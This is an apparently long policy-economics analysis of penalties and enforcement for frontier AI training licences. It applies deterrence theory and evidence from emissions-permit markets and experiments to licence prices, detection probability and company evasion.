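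Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, show that gain-based penalties generally have this weakness. If an offence brings in $1,000 and the court estimates the gain at $950, the offender will commit it to keep the remaining $50, even if the victim loses $200,000. They also consider a million people whose gains from an act, and the harm it does, each range from $1 to $100. Courts punish acts that seem to do more harm than good, and they misjudge both amounts by up to a dollar. Social welfare, the total gains minus the total harm, falls by 32% when liability equals the gain but by less than 1% when it equals the harm. Even if courts misjudge harm by up to $25, welfare falls by only 4% under harm-based liability, compared with 35% under gain-based liability.

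The gain-based rule does so badly because it sets the penalty at the level where the offender is indifferent, so any underestimate of the gain makes the offence profitable. A multiple of the gain leaves some margin, and US racketeering law allows fines of up to twice an offender's gross profits. Without forfeiture, though, a fine of twice the profit deters an offender only if the chance of punishment is at least one half.

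A harm-based penalty equals the harm divided by the probability of detection. If one run beyond the cap would do $20 billion of expected harm and the chance of punishment is 0.3, the penalty is about $67 billion. A penalty of $32.3 billion would deter the refused developer, so the authority could underestimate the harm by half and still deter it. This margin for error is widest for the most dangerous runs. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) would add the authority's cost of imposing the fine, which could be substantial if proving a case took years of technical investigation.

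An authority can base the penalty on expected harm without waiting for a disaster. Polinsky and Shavell compare punishing a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with punishing it only if the tank bursts. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a $10 million spill, a guaranteed $1 million fine for using the tank has the same effect as a $10 million fine after a spill, and the company is more likely to be able to pay it. But somebody has to calculate the expected harm, which is as difficult here as it is for a Pigouvian fee. Waiting for the harm is probably still worse, since no one would be able to collect the fine after a large enough disaster.

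Economists also disagree about what the penalty is for. Under the harm-based formula, if a run would do $3.5 billion of harm, the penalty is $11.7 billion and the developer with the $10 billion run trains anyway. In Becker's framework, this is a good result because the offender's gain is larger than the harm. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, objects to counting the offender's gain at all, since society has already condemned the act. For unlicensed training, Stigler's objection seems right in some cases but not others. Society might reasonably count the profits of a safe company whose application an overworked regulator had failed to process, but it is much harder to see why it should count the profits of a company that failed its safety review.

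*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) distinguishes a price, which is money paid to do what is permitted, from a sanction, which is a punishment for doing what is forbidden. According to *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of the article in the magazine *Regulation*, costs rise smoothly under a price but jump at the boundary under a sanction. A sanction is usually far more than enough to deter most people, so moderate changes in its size or in the chance of detection have little effect on their behaviour. People respond much more to a change in where the boundary lies.

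Cooter recommends a price when officials can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is best, and a sanction when they know the right amount but can't measure the harm in each case. A cap on training runs fits the second description better, because the authority has already decided how many runs to allow and has little idea how much harm any particular run will do. The licence price can still determine who gets to train, but the penalty for training without a licence should be a sanction, set well above what any developer could gain by doing so.

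A sanction also makes precise estimates less important. A penalty of $100 billion would deter the developer with the $10 billion run even if the chance of punishment fell to about one in ten. At a probability of 0.3 it would deter runs worth up to about $30 billion, so the authority doesn't need to know whether the developer's gain is $9 billion or $12 billion. The authority must put the threshold in the right place and define it clearly, because crossing it even slightly would be ruinous. It must also be able to collect the penalty, which is far from certain at these amounts.

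### Larger runs

If the penalty is flat, a developer that has decided to break the rule has no reason to keep the violation small. In Stigler's example, a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. Economists call the incentive to choose the smaller offence marginal deterrence.

Suppose a developer that was refused a licence could secretly do a small run that gains $3 billion after concealment costs, or a large one that gains $10 billion. The authority can impose an expected penalty of at most $8 billion. If it imposes that on both, the small run loses money and the large one gains $2 billion, so the developer chooses the large run. If it reduces the expected penalty for small runs to $900 million, the small run gains $2.1 billion, so the developer chooses that instead.

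The reduction has a drawback, as Polinsky and Shavell (1998) point out. A developer that can carry out only a small run would have complied under the $8 billion penalty, but now it gains $2.1 billion by evading. Whether leniency is worthwhile depends on how much more dangerous the large run is and how many developers can carry out only small ones. If the authority can impose an expected penalty above $10 billion, it can deter both runs and avoid this trade-off.

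Charging a caught developer for each FLOP would make penalties rise with compute. Heim and Koessler note that models that cost more to develop use proportionately more training compute, so the charge would be roughly proportional to what the developer had spent. But it might not be proportional to what the developer gained. If the largest model in the world is worth far more than the second largest, V rises faster than compute, and a constant charge per FLOP will be too low for the largest run, which matters most. The rate could instead rise with each tenfold increase in compute.

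A fine set as a multiple of training cost would shrink as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power of machine-learning chips per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. The fine for a run of a given size would therefore fall by about half in two years, although the model would be no safer. A fine set per FLOP would not fall with the price of computing.

Large runs may also be easier to detect, because they need more chips and electricity. If the probability of punishment is 0.6 for a run worth $20 billion and 0.3 for one worth $10 billion, the larger run needs a penalty of $32.8 billion and the smaller one $32.3 billion, so a flat penalty would do. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, study a similar case, in which a company trains a cheap model on the outputs of a rival's better one, and the chance of detection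 grows with the amount of copying. They prove that some finite penalty always stops the copying entirely. They also find that customers lose out, because the company whose model was copied no longer faces competition and can raise its prices. Effective penalties for unlicensed training could protect licence holders from competition in the same way.

However, a developer can reduce its risk by offending less often. Stigler observes that if the chance of detection is p for each offence, the chance of at least one detection in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the authority has a 10% chance of detecting each unlicensed run, it has a 41% chance of catching at least one of five. A single run five times as large might bring in as much money at much lower risk, unless its size makes it easier to detect. That is another reason to make the penalty rise with compute.

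### Late detection

The forfeiture loss depends heavily on when the authority catches the developer. Suppose the $10 billion model earns its money evenly over 30 months. If the authority seizes it after six months, the developer loses $8 billion. After 18 months it loses $4 billion, as in the main example, and after 27 months only $1 billion. With a detection probability of 0.3, the threat of seizure at six months is enough to deter a developer that could have bought a licence, but if seizure would come at 27 months, deterrence also requires a fine of $6.3 billion.

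One remedy is to add the model's past earnings to the fine. The past earnings and the lost future earnings then total $10 billion no matter when the authority acts. For the refused developer, the authority would still have to add $22.3 billion to reach the required penalty. Without that addition, taking away all the model's earnings deters this developer only if the chance of punishment is at least 97%. Delay also weakens the fine. When making its decision, a developer that discounts future money at 10% a year values a fine due in three years at about three-quarters of its face value.

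Money may not be the main thing at stake if developers are racing. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model companies that can develop AI faster by skipping safety precautions. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to a fraction of a safe company's speed. If the fraction is one half, the caught company still has a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival. Only a complete stop reduces its chance to zero. A developer caught late also keeps much of the advantage it gained by using an unlicensed model to speed up its research, hire staff or win customers, even after the model is gone.

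The authority could therefore make caught developers lose more than one model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises the possibility of supplying the latest AI chips only to companies that take part in the regulatory scheme. If losing access to those chips cost a caught developer $20 billion in future profits, L would rise from $4 billion to $24 billion, and the fine for the refused developer would fall from $28.3 billion to $8.3 billion. The lost profits also wouldn't shrink if the model were nearly obsolete when the authority found it.

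### Wrongful findings

High penalties are harmless to licensed developers only if the authority makes no mistakes, and some mistakes would be likely. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models before release, identifies under-reporting of planned compute as the main route to unsanctioned training. An honest developer whose run needed more compute than planned could look much like one that had lied in its application. The developer and the authority might also disagree about whether a failed attempt or later fine-tuning counts towards the compute total.

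Let w be the chance that the authority wrongly punishes a licensed developer for unlicensed training. Buying a licence then yields V − P − K − w(F + L), and the condition for buying becomes

P + K − E ≤ (q − w)(F + L).

The penalty deters only to the extent that q exceeds w. With q at 0.3, an increase in w from 0 to 0.05 raises the necessary penalty from $7.3 billion to $8.8 billion. If w were as high as q, no penalty would deter, because the developer would face the same risk of being penalised with a licence as without one. Stigler makes the same point about criminal law, where convicting innocent people weakens the incentive to stay innocent.

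Mistakes are more expensive when the authority sets the penalty high enough to deter the developer it has refused. With a penalty of $32.3 billion and a 5% chance of error, each licensed developer expects to lose $1.6 billion, about four-fifths of the $2 billion it paid for the licence. In an auction, this expected loss would lower every bid, just as a compliance cost does, so the government would bear most of it. Cautious companies might also use much less compute than their licences allow, the kind of excessive precaution that Polinsky and Shavell (1998) expect when courts make errors.

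A higher standard of proof would reduce wrongful findings but let more offenders go. If it cuts w from 0.05 to 0.01 and q from 0.3 to 0.25, the penalty needed to keep a developer buying licences rises only from $8.8 billion to $9.2 billion, while a licensed developer's expected loss falls from $440 million to about $90 million. But the penalty for the refused developer has to rise from $32.3 billion to $38.8 billion.

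Penalties that depend on intent would probably help more. Cooter notes that sanctions, unlike prices, usually vary with the offender's state of mind. A licensed developer that kept proper records but exceeded its limit by 5% could pay a modest premium for the extra compute. The authority could reserve the heaviest penalty for developers that hid chips or falsified records, because those acts are hard to do by accident.

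### Whether companies calculate this way

No company will know q to the nearest tenth. Becker anticipated this objection and denied that the theory assumes perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation". It requires only that offences become less common when punishment becomes more likely or more severe. This is plausible for AI developers, which employ lawyers and finance departments to assess this sort of risk. But a general tendency is not enough to set the amount of a fine, and the theory helps less with that.

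The formulas assume that a developer is indifferent to risk. Becker shows that if offenders enjoy risk, raising the chance of conviction by some percentage deters more than raising the punishment by the same percentage, and that the reverse holds if they dislike it. He cites studies of seven US felonies in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. Those felonies, such as robbery and car theft, differ greatly from training an AI model, so the result may not carry over. Still, a company that has staked its future on winning a race could easily seek risk. The authority would then get more deterrence from inspections than the formula implies, and less from raising an already large fine.

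V is also the developer's own estimate. A founder who believes that the first company to build a much more capable system will dominate the economy may value the run at hundreds of billions of dollars. A founder who thinks a rival's model would be dangerous may feel obliged to train first. If V is $300 billion and q is 0.3, the penalty must be about $1 trillion.

Companies also act through people whose interests differ from the shareholders'. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that fining a company should lead it to supervise its staff properly, but that the company may still fail to control them if the worst it can threaten is dismissal and lost pay. An engineering manager who expects a large bonus for a successful model might hide a run from the company's lawyers. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that prison sentences for individuals may be worthwhile in such cases, even if the company can afford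 the fine.

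## What is a licence worth when some unlicensed runs go undetected?

A developer that thinks a licence is too expensive can train without one and risk the penalty. It will therefore never pay more for a licence than evasion would cost it. Solving the compliance condition for the licence price gives the most it will pay:

P ≤ E + q(F + L) − K.

The right side is a ceiling on the price. Better detection, heavier penalties and more expensive concealment raise the ceiling. Compliance costs lower it, because only licensed developers bear them. If scarcity alone would push the price above the ceiling, the price stops at the ceiling and some developers train without a licence. Otherwise scarcity sets the price, as it does under full enforcement.

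### Six developers and three licences

In the earlier auction example, six developers would pay at most $6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 billion for one of three licences. Suppose the fine is $5 billion, a caught developer forfeits another $4 billion, hiding a run costs $300 million and compliance costs $500 million. The ceiling is then 0.3 + 9q − 0.5, or 9q − 0.2, in billions of dollars.

| Chance of punishment | Ceiling | Licence price | Runs | Unlicensed runs | Auction revenue |
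|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4.3 billion | $3 billion | 3 | 0 | $9 billion |
| 0.3 | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 4 | 1 | $7.5 billion |
| 0.2 | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion | 5 | 2 | $4.8 billion |
| 0.1 | $0.7 billion | $0.7 billion | 6 | 3 | $2.1 billion |

When the chance of punishment is 0.3, evasion costs $3 billion on average, made up of $300 million for concealment and $2.7 billion in expected penalties. The fourth developer, whose run is worth $3.5 billion, therefore gains an average of $500 million by training without a licence. The fifth developer stays below the threshold because its run is worth $2.5 billion.

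The ceiling equals the scarcity price of $3 billion when q is about 0.36. Each extra percentage point of detection adds $90 million to the price of a licence up to that point, after which better detection doesn't raise the price. If q is below about 0.02, developers won't take a licence even for free, because complying would cost more than evading.

Weak enforcement also limits how far a cap can reduce the number of training runs. With q at 0.3, four developers would train even without a licence. If the authority cuts the number of licences from three to two, the price stays at $2.5 billion and there are still four runs, but two of them are unlicensed instead of one. If it issues four licences, the price falls to $2 billion, all four developers buy one, and revenue rises from $7.5 billion to $8 billion. An authority that can't improve detection would do better to issue the fourth licence,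 which would at least let it test that developer's model.

A fixed fee can fail more completely than an auction. If the authority charges $3.5 billion when the ceiling is $2.5 billion, all four developers train without a licence. In an auction with no minimum price, the price falls until three of the four prefer to buy.

The auction price also absorbs compliance costs. An earlier calculation showed that stricter safety tests require a much larger fine, but it assumed a fixed licence price. In an auction, an extra $100 million of compliance costs lowers both the bids and the ceiling by $100 million, so the government loses revenue but the incentive to evade doesn't change. This holds until the price reaches zero, which at a q of 0.3 would take another $2.5 billion of compliance costs per run.

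The example assumes that all six developers face the same expected penalty. Suppose instead that the developer with the most valuable run owns a well-hidden data centre and faces a detection probability of 0.1, while the others face 0.5. It will pay at most $700 million for a licence, so it trains without one. The other five compete for the three licences, and the highest losing bid, which sets the price, falls by a third to $2 billion. The ceiling for these five developers is still $4.3 billion.

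A penalty that is the same for every developer also doesn't determine which one evades. At a price of $2.5 billion, all four are indifferent between buying a licence and evading, so the unlicensed run could be the most valuable one. If a caught developer forfeited the whole value of its run instead of a flat $4 billion, developers with more valuable runs would lose more if caught. The three with the most valuable runs would then buy licences at about $2.35 billion each, and the fourth would evade.

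### Permit markets in which firms cheat

This reasoning comes from economists' work on emissions permits and fishing quotas, not on AI. In *Marketable Pollution Permits with Incomplete Enforcement* (Keeler, 1990), firms face an expected penalty for each unit of pollution beyond what their permits allow. If the expected penalty per unit is constant, no firm will pay more than that amount for a permit, since it could pollute without one and risk the penalty instead.

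Keeler finds that, under a constant penalty, tradable permits lead to less pollution than giving every firm the same fixed limit, without increasing the number of violators. To see why, suppose that q is 0.3 and that the authority gives licences to the developers in the example with the $5, 2 and 1 billion runs and forbids resale. All three recipients train, and the developers with the $6, 4 and 3 billion runs train without licences. If resale is legal, the recipients with the $2 and 1 billion runs sell their licences for $2.5 billion each and stay below the threshold. The number of runs falls from six to four, and only one of them is unlicensed.

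The result is less favourable when the penalty per unit changes with the size of the violation. If the penalty starts low and rises, and the permit price is above the penalty for the first unit, every firm in Keeler's model exceeds its permits by a little. This matters for licences sold by the FLOP because a regulator might reasonably be lenient about small overruns. If permits cost $10 million per 10^24 FLOP and the authority notices half of all overruns, every developer has a reason to overrun unless the charge for a small overrun is at least $20 million per 10^24 FLOP.

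If the penalty per unit of pollution falls as the violation grows, each firm either holds permits for all its pollution or sells every permit and pays penalties on all of it. A flat penalty for an unlicensed run has the same effect.

Malik (1990), in *Markets for Pollution Control when Firms Are Noncompliant*, shows that if the chance of an audit is constant, or depends only on the size of the violation, a cheating firm pollutes as much as an honest firm would at the same permit price. But the cheating firm buys fewer permits, so total demand and the price fall. Honest firms then pollute more than they would have at the higher price.

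Malik can't rule out the opposite result, because a firm's permits may affect how closely inspectors look at it. Suppose inspectors rarely question a data centre that has a licensed run, so the probability of detecting a second, hidden run there is 0.1 instead of 0.3. The licence then reduces its holder's expected penalties by $1.8 billion, and a dishonest developer will outbid an honest one for it. The risk seems real for AI, since a licensed run gives a company a good explanation for owning thousands of chips and using a lot of electricity.

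Fishing quotas provide another exception. *Non-compliance and the quota price in an ITQ fishery* (Hatcher, 2005) finds that cheating always lowers the quota price if the expected penalty depends on the absolute size of the violation, but may raise it if the penalty depends on the violation's size relative to the quota held. A developer that holds permits for 50 units of compute and uses 100 exceeds its permits by 100%. Using one more unit raises the excess to 102%, whereas buying one more permit lowers it to about 96%. Where penalties are relative, buying permits is thus an unusually effective way for a cheating firm to reduce them. *Market power and compliance with output quotas* (Hatcher, 2010) corrects an error in the earlier paper but still finds that cheating firms facing relative penalties pay more for quota than the extra output is worth to them. An authority that wants the price to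 reflect enforcement should therefore base the penalty on the amount of unlicensed compute, not on that amount relative to the permits held.

In *Endogenous Monitoring and Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System*, Stranlund and Dhanda add an inspection agency with a fixed budget. In their model, each cheating firm buys permits until the price of another permit equals the expected penalty it would avoid. More inspections increase demand for permits and raise their price, which makes cheating more tempting and offsets part of the benefit. They also conclude that the agency should inspect all firms equally if audit costs and penalties are the same for every firm, because the size of a firm's violation depends on the permit price and its risk of punishment, not on how dirty its factory is.

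That advice would probably be wrong for training licences, because a training run either goes ahead or doesn't, whereas a factory can exceed its permits by one tonne. With q at 0.3, the developers with the two least valuable runs wouldn't evade anyway, so inspecting every developer equally would waste a third of the budget on them.

The price ceiling carries over well, because it requires only that a developer can compare the costs of obeying and evading. Other assumptions fit a market of six developers badly. Malik assumes that each firm is too small to affect the permit price, as do Stranlund and Dhanda. Malik warns that in a small market, one cheating firm can change the price for everyone, as the developer with the hidden data centre did above. If the authority catches that developer, and the developer then expects a detection probability of 0.5, it will start bidding again and the price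 will jump from $2 billion back to $3 billion. The authority would have to decide whether to hold a special auction or make the developer wait for the next one. In the models, inspectors also know which firms to visit, but an unlicensed run may take place in a data centre the authority doesn't know about.

Weak enforcement can make a small market more competitive. *Further Results on Permit Markets with Market Power and Cheating* (Malik, 2001) shows that a dominant firm may keep permits off the market by holding more than it needs, and that some cheating may benefit society by reducing the damage. According to Hatcher, the firm in Malik's analysis keeps spare permits only if it received too many to begin with. The leading developer in the earlier hoarding example bought its spare licence instead, but with q at 0.3 it would waste its money, because the rival would train without a licence.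 The added competition would then come from an unsupervised frontier model, a risk that outweighs the benefit if the licences exist to prevent disasters.

### A cap that behaves partly like a fee

Montero (2002), in *Prices versus quantities with incomplete enforcement*, extends Weitzman's comparison of fees and caps to regulators who can't catch every violation. As Montero (2004), in *Markets for Environmental Protection*, explains, when obeying the cap turns out to be more expensive than expected, more firms cheat, so pollution rises and costs don't rise as much. The same happens to the six developers if the authority misjudges demand:

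| Actual bids | Full enforcement | Chance of punishment 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as high as expected | Three runs, price $6 billion | Five runs, two unlicensed, price $2.5 billion |
| As expected | Three runs, price $3 billion | Four runs, one unlicensed, price $2.5 billion |
| Half as high as expected | Three runs, price $1.5 billion | Three runs, price $1.5 billion |

The cap holds when demand is weak, but when demand is strong there are as many runs as under a fully enforced fee of $2.5 billion. This assumes that the forfeiture loss stays at $4 billion when the runs become more valuable. If the loss doubled along with the runs' value, the ceiling would rise to $3.7 billion, but there would still be five runs.

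Montero nevertheless finds that incomplete enforcement strengthens the case for a cap over a fee, because firms evade fees as well. In the model, a firm that inspectors catch has to comply in the next period, after which it can cheat again. Let g be the share of would-be cheats that are complying at any given time. In the notation used earlier for Weitzman's result, the average advantage of a fee over a cap becomes

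gσ²[d − (2 − g)h]/(2d²).

With full enforcement, g is 1 and the formula reduces to Weitzman's. With an inspection probability of 0.3, g is about 0.23, and a fee is better only if d is more than 1.77 times h. For the six developers, d is $1 billion, so a cap is better if each additional run does over about $570 million more harm than the one before, compared with $1 billion under full enforcement.

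This result compares a cap with a fee when both are imperfectly enforced. It doesn't show that such a cap is safe, because firms exceed the cap when demand is strong, which is probably when runs are most dangerous. The assumption that a caught firm complies in the next period is also less reassuring for AI than for pollution, because one unlicensed run may be enough to produce a dangerous model.

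The earlier objection to selling extra licences whenever the price reaches a set level matters much less if enforcement is weak, because the extra runs happen anyway. With doubled bids and q at 0.3, the authority could offer extra licences at $2.4 billion, just below the ceiling. Five developers would still train, but all would have licences, and the authority could test their models. Improving detection would be better still, but that may take years.

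### What a falling price can tell a regulator

If the licence price drops from $3 billion to $2.5 billion, the drop alone doesn't show whether the cap is holding. The fourth developer's run may have lost $500 million in value, in which case there are three runs and the cap is holding. Or the chance of punishment may have fallen to 0.3, in which case there is now a fourth, unlicensed run.

A fall in demand for licences can even reduce evasion. *Taxes, Permits, and the Adoption of Abatement Technology under Imperfect Compliance* (Villegas and Coria, 2009) finds that under tradable permits, violations decline as cleaner technology spreads, provided the regulator does not change the cap. For AI, the equivalent would be a technique that made models below the threshold almost as good as those above it. Licences would become cheaper, and developers would have less reason to train without one.

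The authority could learn more from the full set of bids than from the price alone. If demand has weakened but enforcement is sound, the six developers bid $6, 5, 4, 2.5, 2 and 1 billion. If enforcement is weak, nobody bids above the ceiling, so four developers bid $2.5 billion and the other two bid $2 billion and $1 billion. Several identical bids at the top would therefore be a warning sign of weak enforcement. But real developers have different concealment costs and estimates of q, which would spread the bids out, and a developer that planned to evade might not bid at all. In the example, its absence would lower the price to $2 billion.

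The authority could also test how the price responds to the number of licences. If demand has fallen, withholding one licence raises the price from $2.5 billion to $4 billion. If the price is at the ceiling, withholding one leaves the price unchanged and leads to another unlicensed run, which makes the test rather dangerous. Offering an extra licence is safer only if the authority can tolerate another licensed run.

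When the price is at the ceiling, the authority can estimate the detection probability that developers expect:

q = (P + K − E)/(F + L).

A price of $2.5 billion implies a q of 0.3. If concealment costs $800 million instead of $300 million, the same price implies a q of about 0.24. The authority knows the fine and can ask licensed developers about compliance costs, but it has no good way to learn what concealment costs. The estimate also reflects developers' beliefs about how closely the authority is watching, which may be wrong.

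A stable licence price is weak evidence that detection is working. In the example, the price is $3 billion whether q is 0.4 or 0.9, so the authority could lose more than half its ability to catch evaders without the price changing. The price also doesn't reflect evasion by developers who would never have won a licence. If the developer with the $1 billion bid has a hidden data centre and faces a detection probability of 0.1, it gains $300 million by evading.

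This blind spot includes the developers a regulator is most likely to worry about. A company that failed its safety review can't bid, so its decision to train in secret has no effect on demand for licences. Licences could sell for their full scarcity price even if the most dangerous applicant was training without one.

Keeler suggests using trades to decide where to inspect, because they reveal which firms find compliance expensive. For AI, the obvious targets would be a developer that bid heavily and lost, or one that sold its licence but kept buying chips. A careful evader would avoid giving these signals, though that might mean giving up a legal licence or a profitable sale.

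### Licences as assets and their holders as informants

A licence that lasts several years is worth the total that buyers expect it to save them over those years. Suppose a licence allows one run a year for three years. If everyone expects q to stay at 0.5, it is worth $9 billion, ignoring interest. If they expect q to fall to 0.3 next year and 0.1 the year after, it is worth 3 + 2.5 + 0.7, or $6.2 billion. That expectation lowers today's price by almost a third, although current enforcement hasn't changed.

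Long licences therefore give an earlier but noisier warning than annual ones. If buyers think there is an even chance that the next government will let q fall from 0.5 to 0.1, they will value a future year of the licence at $1.85 billion instead of $3 billion. The price would then move with opinion polls, rumours about budget cuts and forecasts of demand for AI. The authority would have to separate expectations about q from expectations about demand, rather than current facts about each.

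Holders of long licences have a financial interest in strict enforcement. Keeler argues that firms that sell permits should be less opposed to spending more on enforcement, and may even support it, because tougher penalties often raise permit prices. In the example, raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 adds $500 million to the value of each one-year licence. A developer that must buy a new licence every year benefits from weak enforcement before each auction, because it lowers the price, and from strict enforcement afterwards, because it keeps out unlicensed competitors.

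Licence holders may also be good at spotting evasion. They know roughly how much computing a given level of performance requires, and they hire one another's engineers. Reporting a rival is much cheaper than buying a licence and leaving it idle to keep the rival out of the market. But every licence holder benefits when the authority shuts down an unlicensed run, while the company that investigates bears the whole cost, so each may wait for another to act. The authority could offer a reward of, say, a tenth of the $5 billion fine. That would be $500 million, enough to pay for a great deal of investigation.

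Such a large reward would encourage weak or malicious accusations, which a company could use to learn about a rival's research or delay its next model. The authority would have to punish accusers who knowingly made false reports. Two developers that are both carrying out unlicensed runs may also stay silent, because each can expose the other. Reports would then become scarce as evasion spread.

### How evasion can overwhelm inspectors

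In Stranlund and Dhanda's model, an agency can afford only a fixed number of audits, so each firm's chance of being audited is that number divided by the number of firms. An agency can likewise investigate only a limited number of suspected training runs, so more evasion can lower the chance that any one run is investigated, which encourages further evasion.

Suppose the authority has enough staff to investigate one unlicensed run a year, chosen at random, and proves its case 40% of the time. If only one developer evades, its q is 0.4. The fourth developer would lose $400 million on average by training without a licence, so it complies. The price is $3 billion and there are three runs, all licensed.

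If two developers evade, each faces a q of only 0.2. The fourth developer then gains $1.4 billion by evading and the fifth gains $400 million. The licence price falls to $1.6 billion, and there are five runs. The budget, the penalty and the value of the runs are unchanged, so the two outcomes differ only in what developers expect one another to do.

A temporary lapse in enforcement can cause evasion that continues after enforcement recovers. If a staff shortage halves the authority's success rate from 40% to 20% for a year, all six developers have a reason to train, three of them without licences. When the rate returns to 40%, the least valuable run only breaks even and its developer may stop, but the other two unlicensed runs remain profitable. To end them by random investigation, the authority needs a success rate of about 49%. At that rate the fifth developer drops out, which doubles the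 fourth developer's risk and makes it drop out too. A rate of 36% would have been enough to prevent the evasion from starting.

The licence price falls as evasion becomes safer, so developers still buy all three licences, which limits the damage somewhat. Under a fixed fee of $3 billion, nobody would buy a licence once q fell to 0.2, and the authority would have five unlicensed runs to investigate instead of two.

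The authority could also promise to investigate the most valuable unlicensed run first, instead of choosing cases at random. The developer with that run then faces a q of 0.4 no matter how many others evade, so it complies. The developer with the next most valuable run now faces the same q and complies too, and so on down the list, so the same staff can deter everyone. The promise works only if the authority can tell which suspected runs are the most valuable and keeps to the order even when a smaller case would be easier to prove.

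Because there are so few developers, the simplest remedy is to hire enough investigators to pursue every suspected run at once. Licence sales of $9 billion a year would easily pay for them. The authority would have to hire them before evasion spread, because auction revenue falls to $4.8 billion when two developers evade and to $2.1 billion when q falls to 0.1.

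## Do existing licence markets behave this way?

Economists have tested parts of this theory in laboratory experiments where students trade permits, and governments have run markets in permits to pollute, fish and drive taxis for decades. Two predictions matter most for training licences. The first is that when enforcement is weak, the permit price should follow the expected penalty. The second is that when detection is nearly certain, a penalty well above the permit price should make almost everyone comply. In the experiments, prices move in the predicted direction but not always by the predicted amount. The large pollution markets fit the second prediction, but they are also strictly monitored, so it is hard to tell how much the penalties contribute to compliance.

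### Student markets with random audits

In *Direct and market effects of enforcing emissions trading programs* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2006), 138 students at the University of Massachusetts traded permits in 27 markets of eight people. Each student ran an imaginary firm that was required to hold one permit for every unit it produced, but could break this rule. After each five-minute round, a computer audited each firm with a known probability and fined any audited firm that had produced more than its permits covered. The instructions never mentioned pollution, so that students' views on the environment wouldn't affect their choices.

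The fine per unit rose with the size of the violation. Under weak enforcement, the chance of an audit was 0.35 and fines started at about $2 a unit in the experiment's currency. Two stronger versions each raised the expected fine per unit by about $3.50. One doubled the chance of an audit to 0.70 and started fines at about $6, while the other kept the chance at 0.35 and started fines at about $12.

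Stronger enforcement raised the permit price by $2.56, compared with a predicted rise of about $2. The predicted rise is smaller than the increase in the expected fine because firms also reduce their violations, and smaller violations carry a lower fine per unit. The average violation fell by 1.35 units. It would have fallen by 1.66 if the permit price had not risen, so the higher price offset 18% of the reduction, compared with a predicted 58%.

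Murphy and Stranlund found no significant difference between frequent audits and heavy fines, as the formula q(F + L) implies. But in the markets with the fewest permits, the average price was $9.61 with frequent audits and $13.26 with heavy fines, although theory predicted about $8 for both. Only three markets ran under each set of conditions, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. This evidence is too weak to justify an authority replacing inspectors with larger fines.

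The students also complied more often than the theory predicts. Murphy and Stranlund set the fines low enough that every firm would gain by exceeding its permits, yet students complied in 27% of cases, according to the study's working-paper version (Murphy and Stranlund, 2004). Compliance may depend on how the instructions are worded. Cason and Raymond (2010) found that students complied less often when the instructions described the permits in environmental terms, although prices didn't change.

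The initial allocation also affected cheating, which was surprising because in theory a firm's choice to cheat doesn't depend on how many free permits it receives. In the experiment, students who started with more permits than they were expected to need held on to some of them, and students who had to buy committed larger violations. Prices were above the theoretical level in eight of the nine treatments. If developers behaved the same way, those that received free training licences would be slow to sell them, and those that had to buy would be more likely to evade.

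### Certain detection

Restiani and Betz (2010), in *The Effects of Penalty Design on Market Performance*, tested the second prediction with 240 students at the University of New South Wales. The computer checked every firm in every period, so q was 1. A firm could comply by buying permits at auction or from other firms, or by installing equipment that eliminated its emissions. In theory, the permit price would be about $38 in the experiment's currency, and any fine above that would produce full compliance.

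| Penalty for each missing permit | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Fine of 1.2 times the predicted price | 81% |
| Fine of 3 times the predicted price | 91% |
| Surrender one permit in the next period | 93% |
| Surrender three permits in the next period | 92% |
| Surrender one permit and pay 1.2 times the auction price | 94% |

In the markets with the smaller fine of $45, students bid more than the theory predicted and the average auction price was also $45, so breaking the rule cost about as much as obeying it. Prices fell towards the predicted level in later rounds, but compliance stayed at around 80%. A fine only slightly above the expected price seems to leave too little room for error, even when the authority catches everyone.

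Tripling the price still didn't produce full compliance, probably more because of mistakes than deliberate cheating. A firm could change its emissions only by installing the equipment. Some firms installed it and also held more permits than they needed, which left others short. Such accidental violations should be rarer in AI, because a developer that fails to get a licence can postpone its run. Disputes over what counts towards the compute total would be a more likely cause of violations.

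The results for surrendering permits call for some caution because the game had only two periods. A firm that was short in the second period had no later permits to give up, so it lost its entire revenue for that period, $2,800, instead. Fear of that loss may explain much of the high compliance.

### Making good the missing permits

Most emissions schemes require offenders to pay a fine and also to surrender the missing permits later, so the fine doesn't cap the permit price. Suppose the fine is €100 a tonne and a permit costs €150. If firms only had to pay the fine, none would buy a permit at €150, and the price would fall to €100. But if a firm must also surrender a permit next year, and the price is still €150, the violation costs it €250. The firm gains from violating only if it expects the price to fall by more than €100. The fine therefore limits only how much extra a firm will pay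 to have a permit this year instead of next year.

This depends on catching offenders. If the price is steady and the firm has no other costs to consider, it will buy a permit as long as P ≤ q(F + P), which gives

P ≤ qF/(1 − q).

At a detection probability of 0.99, the ceiling is 99 times the fine, which is too high to matter in practice. At 0.5 it equals the fine, and at 0.3 it is 43% of the fine, not much better than the 30% with the fine alone.

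Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon (2011), in *An experimental analysis of compliance in dynamic emissions markets*, tested how small the fine for a missing permit can be when the shortfall is also deducted from a firm's later allocation. Their 72 students could save permits for later and had to report their own production. The predicted permit price was between $74 and $79. The fine was only $20 per missing permit until the last period, when it rose to $100 because there was no later allocation to deduct from. Students were audited with a probability of 0.7 and, if audited, paid a further $60 for each unit they had not reported. They held enough permits 96% of the time, and 92% of their reports were honest.

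When the researchers halved the audit probability to 0.35, students still held enough permits 92% of the time, but 27% of their reports were false. Students who under-reported could keep permits they should have used up, then sell them or use them later. Total production rose, and in the later stages the price was about $5 lower than under frequent audits.

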